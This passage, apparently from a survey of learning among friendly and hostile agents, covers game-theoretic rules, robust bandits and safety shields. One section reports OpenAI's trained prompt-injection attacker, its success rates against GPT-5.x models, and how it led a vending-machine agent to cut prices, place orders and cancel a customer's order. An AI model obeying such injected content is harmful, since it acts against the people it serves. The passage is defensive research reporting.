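| Soup | PRIM | 94.4 | 86 and 77 |
| Chemicals | Team reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 and 242,364 |
| Chemicals | Sample-based | 105.0 | 297,351 and 78,370 |
| Chemicals | PRIM | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |

PRIM reduced the team's reward by about 10% in both tasks. In the soup task, it cut the harm a hostile step could do by around 60%. In the chemicals task, it removed nearly all the risk. Giving up 10.5 points per episode to avoid a loss of 100,000 is worthwhile if a partner would otherwise cause an explosion more than roughly once in 10,000 episodes.

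Sample-based regularisation did not help with the chemicals, because only one step in 10,000 was hostile and the agents could rarely learn from those steps. The method also needed an adversary that was still learning. When Li and Dennis used one that interfered expertly from the start, the team's reward fell to 65.5. Lauffer and colleagues describe a more extreme version of this problem, in which a partner that always sabotages the team leaves the learner with nothing to learn. Limiting the hostility to single steps mostly avoids this problem.

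The same limit makes the protection incomplete. A hostile cook could block the counter all day, and a measure based on one bad step would miss most of the damage. Li and Dennis also tested only teams with identical rewards, so their results don't show what happens when partners have different goals.

A hostile member of a team of language models can also do harm by giving bad advice. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) presents a benchmark in which agents discuss chess moves while an impostor tries to mislead them. The researchers evolved the impostors' strategies over many trials, because unrealistic attacks make impostor detectors look more reliable than they are.

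### Language-model agents and hostile content

A language-model agent that handles email or browses the web reads text by strangers, some of whom may try to redirect it. Such an attack, called prompt injection, can lead the agent to leak private data or delete files. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's tests of its own models against an attacker trained for the purpose. The attacker received reward when an attack succeeded. The models it attacked were trained at the same time and received reward for resisting and for finishing their original task.

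The researchers restricted the attacker to what an outsider might plausibly control, typically one piece of content that the agent would read. The attacker could test attacks on the model before submitting one. Training the attacker took about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its recent production models.

In scenarios from a 2025 competition, the trained attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 more often than human experts had. OpenAI then used the attacker's attacks to train GPT-5.6, as it had used attacks from earlier versions of the attacker to train each model since GPT-5.2. In the same kind of scenario, the attacker's success rate fell with each newer model from GPT-5.3 onwards, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the competition, once the researchers had corrected a grading error. It did less well on the toughest attacks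 and on types of task kept out of its training, resisting between just over half and 89% of attacks, depending on the test.

A 4% success rate is low for a single attack, but the risk accumulates for an agent that works all day among hostile material. If each of 50 attacks independently has a 4% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 87%. Deployed systems have protections that these tests did not include, so their rates should be lower.

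OpenAI also used the attacker against a working vending machine business in its own office, run by a language-model agent. After practising in a simulation, the attacker achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

Models trained against an attacker that kept improving became more robust than models trained against a fixed one. An attacker trained against a single model tended to settle on a narrow set of attacks. When it had nine frozen models to attack, it found different weaknesses in each, and an attack that worked on one often failed on the others.

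The Go experiments suggest caution about the 4% figure. KataGo also looked safe when it faced the attacker it had practised against, but it lost to one trained against the updated KataGo. OpenAI's attacker had trained on models up to GPT-5.5. It could adjust its attempts after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded, so the test was harder than replaying old attacks but easier than facing an attacker trained entirely against GPT-5.6.

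### Whether skill predicts resistance

A program's average result weights each opponent by how often it appears. If the program wins 99% of ordinary games but always loses to a strategy that appears in one game in a million, that weakness changes its average by about one part in a million. A motivated opponent, however, will use the strategy every time. Ratings and win rates are therefore poor guides to how a program will do against someone who has studied it, and training for a high average barely rewards fixing such weaknesses.

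In the Go results, amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every amateur, so no single scale of skill can rank all three. The attack on the strongest network also worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not on a much earlier and weaker one. That earliest version had not yet acquired this weakness, though it probably had others.

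*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for a card game. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 percentage points apart against an opponent trained to beat them, although the researchers ran only one such test per agent. Newer models aren't reliably safer either. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5 and 8.19% against its successor, Fable 5.1.

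Ability helps in some circumstances. KataGo lost less often to hostile opponents when it searched more, and extra search also makes it stronger in ordinary games. OpenAI's newer models resisted attacks better than its older ones, but they had also practised more against attackers, so the improvement can't be attributed to general ability. Separating the two effects would require comparing models of different ability that had practised equally against attacks.

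## Guarantees for a learner that does not know who is hostile

Nobody could have predicted from KataGo's results against ordinary opponents how badly it would do against an attacker trained to beat it. A guarantee has to cover every opponent in some class, including untested ones. One way to get one is to decide in advance whether the other agents are friends or foes and build that decision into the learning rule.

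### Rules with a fixed assumption

Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, did this in 1994 for zero-sum games with two players. His algorithm, minimax-Q, keeps an estimate for every pair of actions, where $a$ is the learner's action and $b$ the opponent's. With learning rate η, it updates

$$Q(s,a,b)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a,b)+\eta\,\big(r+\gamma V(s')\big),\qquad V(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_b\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(s,a,b).$$

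The learner finds $V(s)$ by solving a linear programme for the largest number $v$ such that some mixture of its actions earns at least $v$ against each $b$. It then plays this mixture, apart from occasional random moves.

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, paired this rule, now called the Foe rule, with a Friend rule that uses the same update for $Q$ but a different value for the next state:

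$$V(s)=\max_{a,b}Q(s,a,b).$$

Both rules settle on fixed values in any game, provided that the learner keeps trying every pair of actions in every state and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace. The factor γ shrinks the errors, as in Shapley's method. But these may not be equilibrium values. Shoham and colleagues explain that the results on convergence to an equilibrium require, for the Foe rule, games with a saddle point, which is an equilibrium where neither player loses if the other departs from it. For the Friend rule, they require a joint action that gives every player its highest payoff. The estimated games must have the relevant property throughout learning. Shoham and colleagues found it hard to think of natural examples other than zero-sum and common-payoff games.

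The Foe rule is useful even when its values are not equilibrium values. Once it has converged, its policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big]\ \ge\ V(s)$$

in every state, whatever the other agent does. Applying this inequality again to $V(s')$, then to the state after that, and so on, shows that the learner's expected return from $s$ is at least $V(s)$. The argument doesn't mention the other agent's rewards, so this floor holds in general-sum games too. It does require that the learner has the game right and that the other agent can't see the result of the learner's randomisation before it moves.

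The Friend rule guarantees no such minimum. The learner plays its half of the best joint action, but nothing makes the other agent play the other half. Even a real friend may not play it if two joint actions are equally good and the agents pick different ones.

Littman compared minimax-Q with ordinary Q-learning in a simplified game of soccer, in which two players compete for a ball on a 4 × 5 grid. They move at the same time, and a player carrying the ball loses it by walking into the other. If an attacker always makes the same move in the same position, a defender can block it forever. Littman trained each policy for a million steps, against either random play or another learner of the same kind, then froze the policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The table shows the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

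| Learning rule | Trained against | Random player | Hand-written player | Its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | random player | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q | another minimax-Q learner | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning | random player | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning | another Q-learner | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The policy with the best results against the random and hand-written players won no games against its challenger. The minimax-Q policies did much better, but a fully trained one would have won half its games, so Littman concluded that they had not yet converged. The guaranteed minimum applies to the finished policy, and a learner can fall well below it while training.

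### What a wrong assumption costs

Suppose a delivery robot can go through a corridor or across a yard. A caretaker opens one of two doors at the same time as the robot sets off, and the robot's reward depends on both choices.

| Robot's route | Inner door open | Outer door open |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 8 | 0 |
| Yard | 2 | 6 |

The Friend rule sends the robot down the corridor every time. The Foe rule sends it there with probability $x$, which earns an average of $2+6x$ if the inner door is open and $6-6x$ if the outer door is open. The rule sets $x=\tfrac13$, which maximizes the smaller of these two averages and makes both equal 4. If the caretaker knows which rule the robot uses, the average rewards are as follows.

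| Robot's rule | Helpful caretaker | Hostile caretaker | Caretaker who flips a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Foe | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A robot that trusts the caretaker (the Friend rule) gets 4 less reward per trip than one that guards against it (the Foe rule) if the caretaker is hostile, and 4 more if the caretaker is helpful. The Friend rule therefore gives more reward on average if the caretaker is more likely to be helpful than hostile, although it guarantees nothing on any particular trip.

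Sometimes both assumptions lead to the same mistake. Crandall and Goodrich (2010) give a table of the learner's payoffs that fits three kinds of game.

| Learner's action | Other plays c | Other plays d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| b | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The Friend rule picks *a* because it could yield 1.0, and the Foe rule picks *a* because it guarantees at least 0.3. In a game of pure conflict, *a* is correct. But if the other player's payoffs mirror these, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which *b* is cooperation. With a partner that returns cooperation, a learner that always plays *b* gets 0.7 per round, while one that always plays *a* soon gets only 0.3. Neither rule accounts for how the partner will respond in later rounds. Crandall and Goodrich report that their algorithm, M-Qubed, was highly effective in tournaments with 17 learning algorithms across a variety of such games.

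### Good results with both random and hostile rewards

A learner can also start with one assumption and drop it when the evidence goes against it. In bandit problems, the usual algorithms each assume one kind of environment. Over $n$ rounds with $K$ arms, UCB1 has a regret of order $\frac{K}{\Delta}\log n$ if each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best. If an adversary chooses the rewards, its regret can grow in proportion to $n$. Exp3 keeps regret to order $\sqrt{nK\log K}$ against an adversary, but its standard version has a regret of at least order $\sqrt n$ even when the rewards are random. (Regret here compares the learner with the best single arm.)

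Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, asked whether a single algorithm could do nearly as well as the better of these two in each case. Their answer, an algorithm called SAO, has an expected regret of at most

$$O\Big(\frac{K}{\Delta}\log^2 n\,\log K\Big)\ \text{with random rewards},\qquad O\big(\sqrt{nK}\,\log^{3/2}n\,\log K\big)\ \text{with adversarial ones}.$$

A simpler version for two arms works in three phases:

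1. It picks arms by coin flip until the estimated gap between them exceeds $24C/\sqrt t$ in round $t$, where $C$ is of order $\log n$.
2. If this happens in round τ, it then mostly pulls the better arm and picks the other with probability $\tau/(2t)$. After every round, it checks whether the results still look random.
3. If a check fails, it switches permanently to a version of Exp3.

One check tests whether the better arm still leads by roughly the same margin. Another compares two estimates of each arm's average reward, the plain average of the rewards received and an estimate that gives more weight to rewards from unlikely pulls. The two should agree when rewards are random, but an adversary can make them disagree by changing an arm's rewards over time.

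These checks have to work even though the learner rarely pulls the arm that looks worse. The learner needs about $\log^2 n/\Delta^2$ rounds to find the better arm, and the later checks multiply the number of pulls on the worse arm by at most about $\log n$. Each of those pulls adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so the total is of order $\log^3 n/\Delta$, close to the bound for the full algorithm. If a check fails, the learner switches to Exp3, and an adversary that passes every check can add only a little regret.

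Bubeck and Slivkins call SAO a theoretical proof of concept. Its constants are so large that it can lose far more reward than Exp3. For example, if $C=\log n$, the two arms differ by 0.5 in average reward and there are a million rounds, the simple version picks arms by coin flip for about 440,000 rounds. In those rounds it loses about 110,000 in reward, while Exp3's bound on lost reward over all million rounds is about 1,200 if the bound's constant is 1.

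Tsallis-INF, a later algorithm by Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin, does without the checks and the switch. It gives each arm the probability

$$p_i=\frac{4}{\eta_t^2\,(\hat L_i-x)^2},\qquad \eta_t=\frac{2}{\sqrt t},$$

where $\hat L_i$ is the arm's estimated total loss so far and $x$ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. (A round's loss is 1 minus its reward.) If one of two arms is steadily worse by Δ per round, the difference in total loss grows to $\Delta t$, and the worse arm's probability falls to about $1/(\Delta^2t)$. Multiplying by Δ and adding up over all rounds gives a regret of about $\log n/\Delta$. If a foe keeps the two totals within $\sqrt t$ of each other, the algorithm goes on picking the arm that looks worse at least 22% of the time, so it remains hard to predict. Its regret is of order $\sum_i\log n/\Delta_i$ with random rewards, where $\Delta_i$ is the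 shortfall of arm $i$, and $\sqrt{nK}$ with adversarial ones.

*A Near-Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2022) covers problems where pulling one arm also reveals the rewards other arms would have given. *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond* (2023) cites extensions to episodic MDPs. None of these results protects a learner from attackers that see each choice before altering its reward.

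### Regret that counts the environment's reaction

Ordinary regret is also misleading when the environment is a friend. Suppose a learner in the gridworld's green room picks a box by coin flip 1,000 times and finds the reward about 500 times. The friend tries to predict the coin, so each box holds the reward about half the time. With the rewards placed as they were, opening the same box every time would also have found about 500, so the learner's ordinary regret is close to zero. But if the learner had actually done this, the friend would have put nearly all 1,000 rewards in that box.

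Policy regret counts the difference. Let $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the reward in round $t$ after the learner has taken those actions. Over $T$ rounds, policy regret is

$$\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a,\dots,a)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

In the green room, the coin flipper's policy regret is about 500.

Ordinary regret can even favour the wrong behaviour. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, point out that mutual defection is the only outcome of the prisoner's dilemma that leaves neither player with any ordinary regret. With their payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a learner that plays 100 rounds with a tit-for-tat partner gets these results:

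| Learner | Total reward | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Always defects | 102 | 0 | 98 |

The cooperator has a regret of 100 because defecting against a partner that cooperated 100 times would have earned 300. A real tit-for-tat partner would have stopped cooperating after the first defection.

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent with unlimited memory, as Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proved in 2012. A two-action example is enough to show this. The opponent secretly picks one of the actions. If the learner's first action matches, every later reward is 1, and otherwise every later reward is 0. For at least one of the opponent's two possible choices, the learner's first action is wrong with probability at least 1/2, and the learner cannot recover the lost rewards. Its expected policy regret is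 therefore about $T/2$ or more.

The problem becomes manageable if the opponent remembers only the last $m$ rounds. The learner can repeat one action for a batch of $\tau$ rounds before it chooses again. After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the opponent reacts as if the learner had always behaved that way. If a bandit algorithm with a regret of order $\sqrt n$ chooses an action for each batch, the policy regret is of order

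$$\sqrt{\tau T}+\frac{mT}{\tau}.$$

With $\tau=T^{1/3}$ and a fixed $m$, both terms grow like $T^{2/3}$, so the policy regret per round shrinks to zero.

The gridworld's friend has no fixed memory limit, but with a smoothing factor of 0.8, it takes at most four rounds to adjust to a new box. In each batch of 100 rounds, the learner would find the reward at least 96 times with either box.

With the foe, the learner would find the reward at most four times per batch, yet its policy regret could still be low, because the formula compares it only with a learner that always takes the same action, which would also do badly. The remedy is to add coin flipping as a third option, so that for each batch Exp3 chooses among always opening box 1, always opening box 2 and flipping a coin. Over a million rounds, its regret bound is about 180 batches' worth of reward if the constant is 1, or a little under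 2% of the total. The learner should therefore find the reward roughly 94% of the time with the friend and 48% of the time with the foe, without knowing which it faces. A foe that remembers more than one batch could still act as a friend until the learner relies on it.

Even ordinary regret becomes hard to control in games with many states. Exp3 could treat each policy as an arm, but there are so many policies that its bound would be useless. In 2022, Qinghua Liu, Yuanhao Wang and Chi Jin studied learners whose opponents can change their policy in every episode. If opponents reveal their policies after each episode, the learner's regret can grow only as the square root of the number of episodes. This requires either that the learner is compared with only a small set of policies or that the opponents choose from a small set. If neither set is small, the number of episodes required can grow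 exponentially. If opponents keep their policies hidden, the problem can be that hard even when both sets are small, because the learner sees what an opponent did in the states it visited but not what that opponent would have done elsewhere.

### Partners that also limit their regret

Loftin and colleagues make a narrower assumption. They consider a population of agents that have low ordinary regret against anyone and reach a good equilibrium with one another. In one such population, agents begin with an agreed series of moves that tells each other their preferences. An agent stops cooperating if its partner's opening moves don't fit the convention, or if its own regret later rises above a threshold. It then switches for good to multiplicative weights, a rule that moves probability towards actions that would have done well so far. With $N$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, this rule's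 expected regret over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N},$$

which is about 19 for two actions and 1,000 rounds. An impostor that copies the opening moves can therefore gain the agent's trust, but can't exploit it for long.

An outsider doesn't know the population's convention. Loftin and colleagues let it study recordings of the population and imitate a member until average play is close to a good equilibrium. It then commits to a strategy that leads a low-regret partner either to keep to the equilibrium or to move to something the partner prefers. This takes far fewer recordings than learning to imitate a member for the whole game. Low regret alone is not enough, because some pairs of low-regret learners settle on poor outcomes. Loftin and colleagues proved that an outsider may not learn to do well with such learners even from unlimited recordings of them playing each other.

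Their standard for a good equilibrium is based on a single round of the game. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so agents that always defect would count as cooperating successfully.

### Risking only what has been won

Programs for chess and similar games traditionally planned for a perfect opponent. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) describes how researchers realised that knowing an opponent's limits could produce better results than minimax play. But the model of the opponent may be wrong, or the opponent may change. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to exploit an opponent without giving up the minimax guarantee, by risking only what the opponent has already given away.

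Let $v$ be the minimax value of one round and $u(\pi,b)$ the expected reward for policy π if the other agent does $b$. The learner keeps an account $k_t$, which starts at zero. In each round it may use any policy that loses at most $k_t$ compared with $v$ in the worst case, and afterwards it updates the account:

$$\min_b u(\pi_t,b)\ \ge\ v-k_t,\qquad k_{t+1}=k_t+u(\pi_t,b_t)-v.$$

The first condition stops the account from going below zero. The second means that after $T$ rounds the learner's expected rewards add up to $Tv+k_{T+1}$, which is at least $Tv$.

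Suppose the caretaker can also leave both doors open, so that the reward is 8 in the corridor and 6 in the yard. The minimax value is still 4, because a foe has no reason to do this. On the first trip the robot takes the corridor with probability 1/3, as before. If both doors are open, its expected reward is 6.67, and the 2.67 above the minimax value goes into the account. On the second trip it can then take the corridor with probability 7/9. Its expected reward on that trip is at worst 1.33, which brings the total to 8, twice the minimax value. If both doors stay open, the account rises to 6.22 after the second trip, and the robot can take the corridor every time from the third trip on. Its total expected reward is then only 1.78 less than if it had always taken the corridor.

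The account must use expected rewards, not the robot's actual winnings. Suppose the caretaker opens only the inner door on the first trip. The minimax policy gives the robot an expected reward of 4, so the caretaker has given it nothing extra. But a third of the time the robot takes the corridor and gets 8. If it treats the extra 4 as winnings and always takes the corridor on the next trip, a foe can open the outer door and leave it with nothing on that trip. Its expected total over the two trips then falls to 6.67, below the guaranteed 8.

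In this example, the method can't start if the caretaker always opens exactly one door, because the robot's minimax policy then earns 4 whichever door it is. The account stays at zero, so the robot can never depart from that policy, and a friendly caretaker can't help it. The same is true in the matching game. A designer can fix this by starting the account at a small amount $c$, which lowers the guarantee to $Tv-c$. With $c=40$, the robot could try the corridor ten times in a row to see whether the caretaker starts opening the inner door. Over 10,000 trips, this would lower the guaranteed average from 4 to 3.996.

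Another method, restricted Nash response, sets the risk according to how far the learner trusts its model of the opponent. The learner computes an equilibrium of a game in which the opponent follows the model with probability $p$ and is otherwise free to do its worst. Suppose the robot's model says that the caretaker opens the inner door 75% of the time. The corridor then earns 6 on average and the yard earns 3, so the robot chooses $x$ to maximise

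$$p\,(3+3x)+(1-p)\min(2+6x,\ 6-6x).$$

It keeps to the minimax policy if $p$ is below two thirds and always takes the corridor if $p$ is above. At exactly two thirds, every mixture of the two is equally good. For instance, taking the corridor two thirds of the time earns 5 if the model is right and at least 2 if it's wrong. Unlike the account, this method lets the learner exploit the opponent from the first round, but a learner that trusts a wrong model can fall below $v$ in every round.

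### Shields

Past winnings don't help if one bad round destroys the robot. A shield is a program that checks each action before the learner takes it and blocks any that could lead to an accident. To build one, a designer needs to know which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are or what anyone's goals are. Let $W_0$ be the set of states in which no accident has happened. The designer repeatedly removes the states from which the others could force an accident:

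$$W_{k+1}=\{s\in W_k:\ \text{some action } a \text{ keeps the next state in } W_k \text{ whatever the others do}\}.$$

With finitely many states, this process stops at some set $W$. In each state of $W$, the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the learner inside $W$. The learner can use any rule to pursue reward with the permitted actions. If it wrongly trusts a foe, it may lose reward, but it can't have an accident. The learner also doesn't need to hide its randomisation, as it does for the minimax floor, because the condition already allows for a foe that sees each action before responding.

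Suppose the can-collecting robot uses one unit of charge per step, and someone can block its way for at most three steps before it gets back to the dock. It is safe if its charge is at least its distance from the dock plus 3. Five cells away with 10 units, it may go one cell further, but with 9 units it may not. On a full battery of 20 units, it can go 8 cells from the dock, compared with 10 if nobody could block it. The guarantee therefore shortens its range by two cells, even if nobody ever gets in its way. If someone could block it indefinitely, the only safe policy would be to stay at the dock.

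Worst-case shields can also bring a group of robots to a standstill. When two robots meet at a crossing, each shield assumes that the other robot might enter at any moment, so both robots wait forever. A shared right-of-way rule solves this, because each shield can then assume that the other robot will follow the rule. The safety guarantee no longer holds if somebody hijacks one robot.

### Leaving room for a cooperative human

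Reactive synthesis computes a complete strategy that finishes a task whatever the others do, rather than only blocking bad actions. The designer writes the task as a logical formula and models the interaction as a game in which the robot and a human take turns. Earlier methods assumed the human was purely adversarial. In *Let's Collaborate*, Muvvala, Amorese and Lahijanian (2022) say that this assumption produces "unfriendly" robots, which avoid people even when cooperation would save energy.

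In the main example, a robot arm builds an arch out of blocks. It can work either where a human can't reach or near the human, who may leave the blocks alone or move them. The table shows the energy the robot uses in a simplified version. Regret is how much more energy the robot used than the least it could have used given the same behaviour by the human.

| Where the robot builds | Human leaves blocks alone | Human interferes | Highest regret |
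|---|---|---|---|
| Near the human | 1 (regret 0) | 7 (regret 2) | 2 |
| Away from the human | 5 (regret 4) | 5 (regret 0) | 4 |

A robot that minimises its worst-case energy use builds away from the human and uses 5 units. One that minimises its worst-case regret builds near the human and may use 7. Building near the human uses less energy on average if the human interferes less than two thirds of the time. The robot can minimise worst-case regret without estimating that probability, but its choice depends on how much damage the human can do. If interference raised energy use to 10, the regret for building near the human would be 5, and the robot would build away from the human instead.

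The robot also has an energy budget it must never exceed. The program computes every course the game could take within the budget and records the best alternative at each choice. It then works backwards to find the strategy with the lowest worst-case regret. Any strategy it finds completes the task within the budget whatever the human does. A larger budget gives the robot more chances to try cooperation before it has to work alone.

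Muvvala and colleagues tested this with a real robot arm. In one run, the human removed a support from an arch that the robot was building nearby. The robot moved to the safe area and finished there, using 6 of the 10 units of energy it was allowed. It would have used 4 if it had worked there from the start. In another test, lining up three blocks took 12 units in the safe area and 2 with a cooperative human. The robot moved away after the human interfered, then came back and finished nearby when a later human move made that possible.

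Raising the budget for the arch from 10 to 18 increased average planning time from 405 to 898 seconds and memory use from about 6 to 22 gigabytes. The guarantee depends on there being a place the human can't reach, because no strategy could guarantee an arch if the human could keep taking blocks away everywhere.

### Learning a shield from an adversary

Many environments are too complicated for anyone to list every possible outcome. In 2023, Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used a trained adversary to estimate which actions are dangerous. Their method, AdvEx-RL, trains three separate policies. The adversary controls the agent and learns to cause as many safety violations as possible. A safety policy learns to behave as differently from the adversary as it can while keeping the expected cost low. The task policy learns to earn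 reward. When the agent is in use, the safety policy takes over whenever

$$Q_{\mathrm{adv}}(s,a)>\text{threshold},$$

where $Q_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the adversary's estimate of the total safety cost that would follow from the task policy's chosen action.

The paper's theoretical argument assumes that the adversary has explored enough to become optimal, and that every state has a safe state next to it. An opponent that can trap the agent violates the second assumption. If the adversary never discovers a kind of accident, the agent will get no warning of it from $Q_{\mathrm{adv}}$. The designer also has to choose the threshold by experiment for each environment.

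The tests included simulated navigation tasks in which attackers disturbed the agent's actions or the researchers changed how the environment behaved. AdvEx-RL did better than seven other methods, with an average safety score of over 75% when the environment varied ten times as much as before. An episode scores 100 if it has no safety violation, and otherwise scores the percentage of its maximum length completed before the violation. For a robot that breaks in a collision, an average of 75 is far weaker than a guarantee, because it could mean that a quarter of the episodes ended in an immediate violation or that every episode ended in one three quarters of the way through.

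Switching between policies can also cause deadlock. The safety policy moves the agent away from an obstacle, the task policy moves it back, and the cycle repeats. Rahman and colleagues note that deadlock may be preferable to an accident if someone can rescue the robot.

### Cost limits under attack

A limit on average cost can also allow for an adversary. If $\mathcal P$ is the set of transition probabilities that an adversary could bring about, the learner solves

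$$\max_\pi\min_{p\in\mathcal P}J_p(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{p\in\mathcal P}J_{c,p}(\pi)\le d.$$

This is stricter than necessary against a single opponent, because the environment that lowers the reward most may differ from the one that causes the most accidents, and the opponent can't create both at once.

For small disturbances, a designer can instead tighten the ordinary limit. Suppose the limit is on accidents per episode, an accident ends the episode, and the adversary can change what happens at any step with probability at most δ. In an episode of $H$ steps, the adversary interferes at least once with probability at most $\delta H$, so it can raise the accident rate by at most $\delta H$. With 100 steps and δ = 0.0005, the increase is at most 0.05. A robot that must stay below 0.1 accidents per episode should therefore have an accident rate of at most 0.05 without the adversary.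 With δ = 0.001, the increase could be as large as 0.1 under this bound, so the robot would have to be free of accidents without the adversary.
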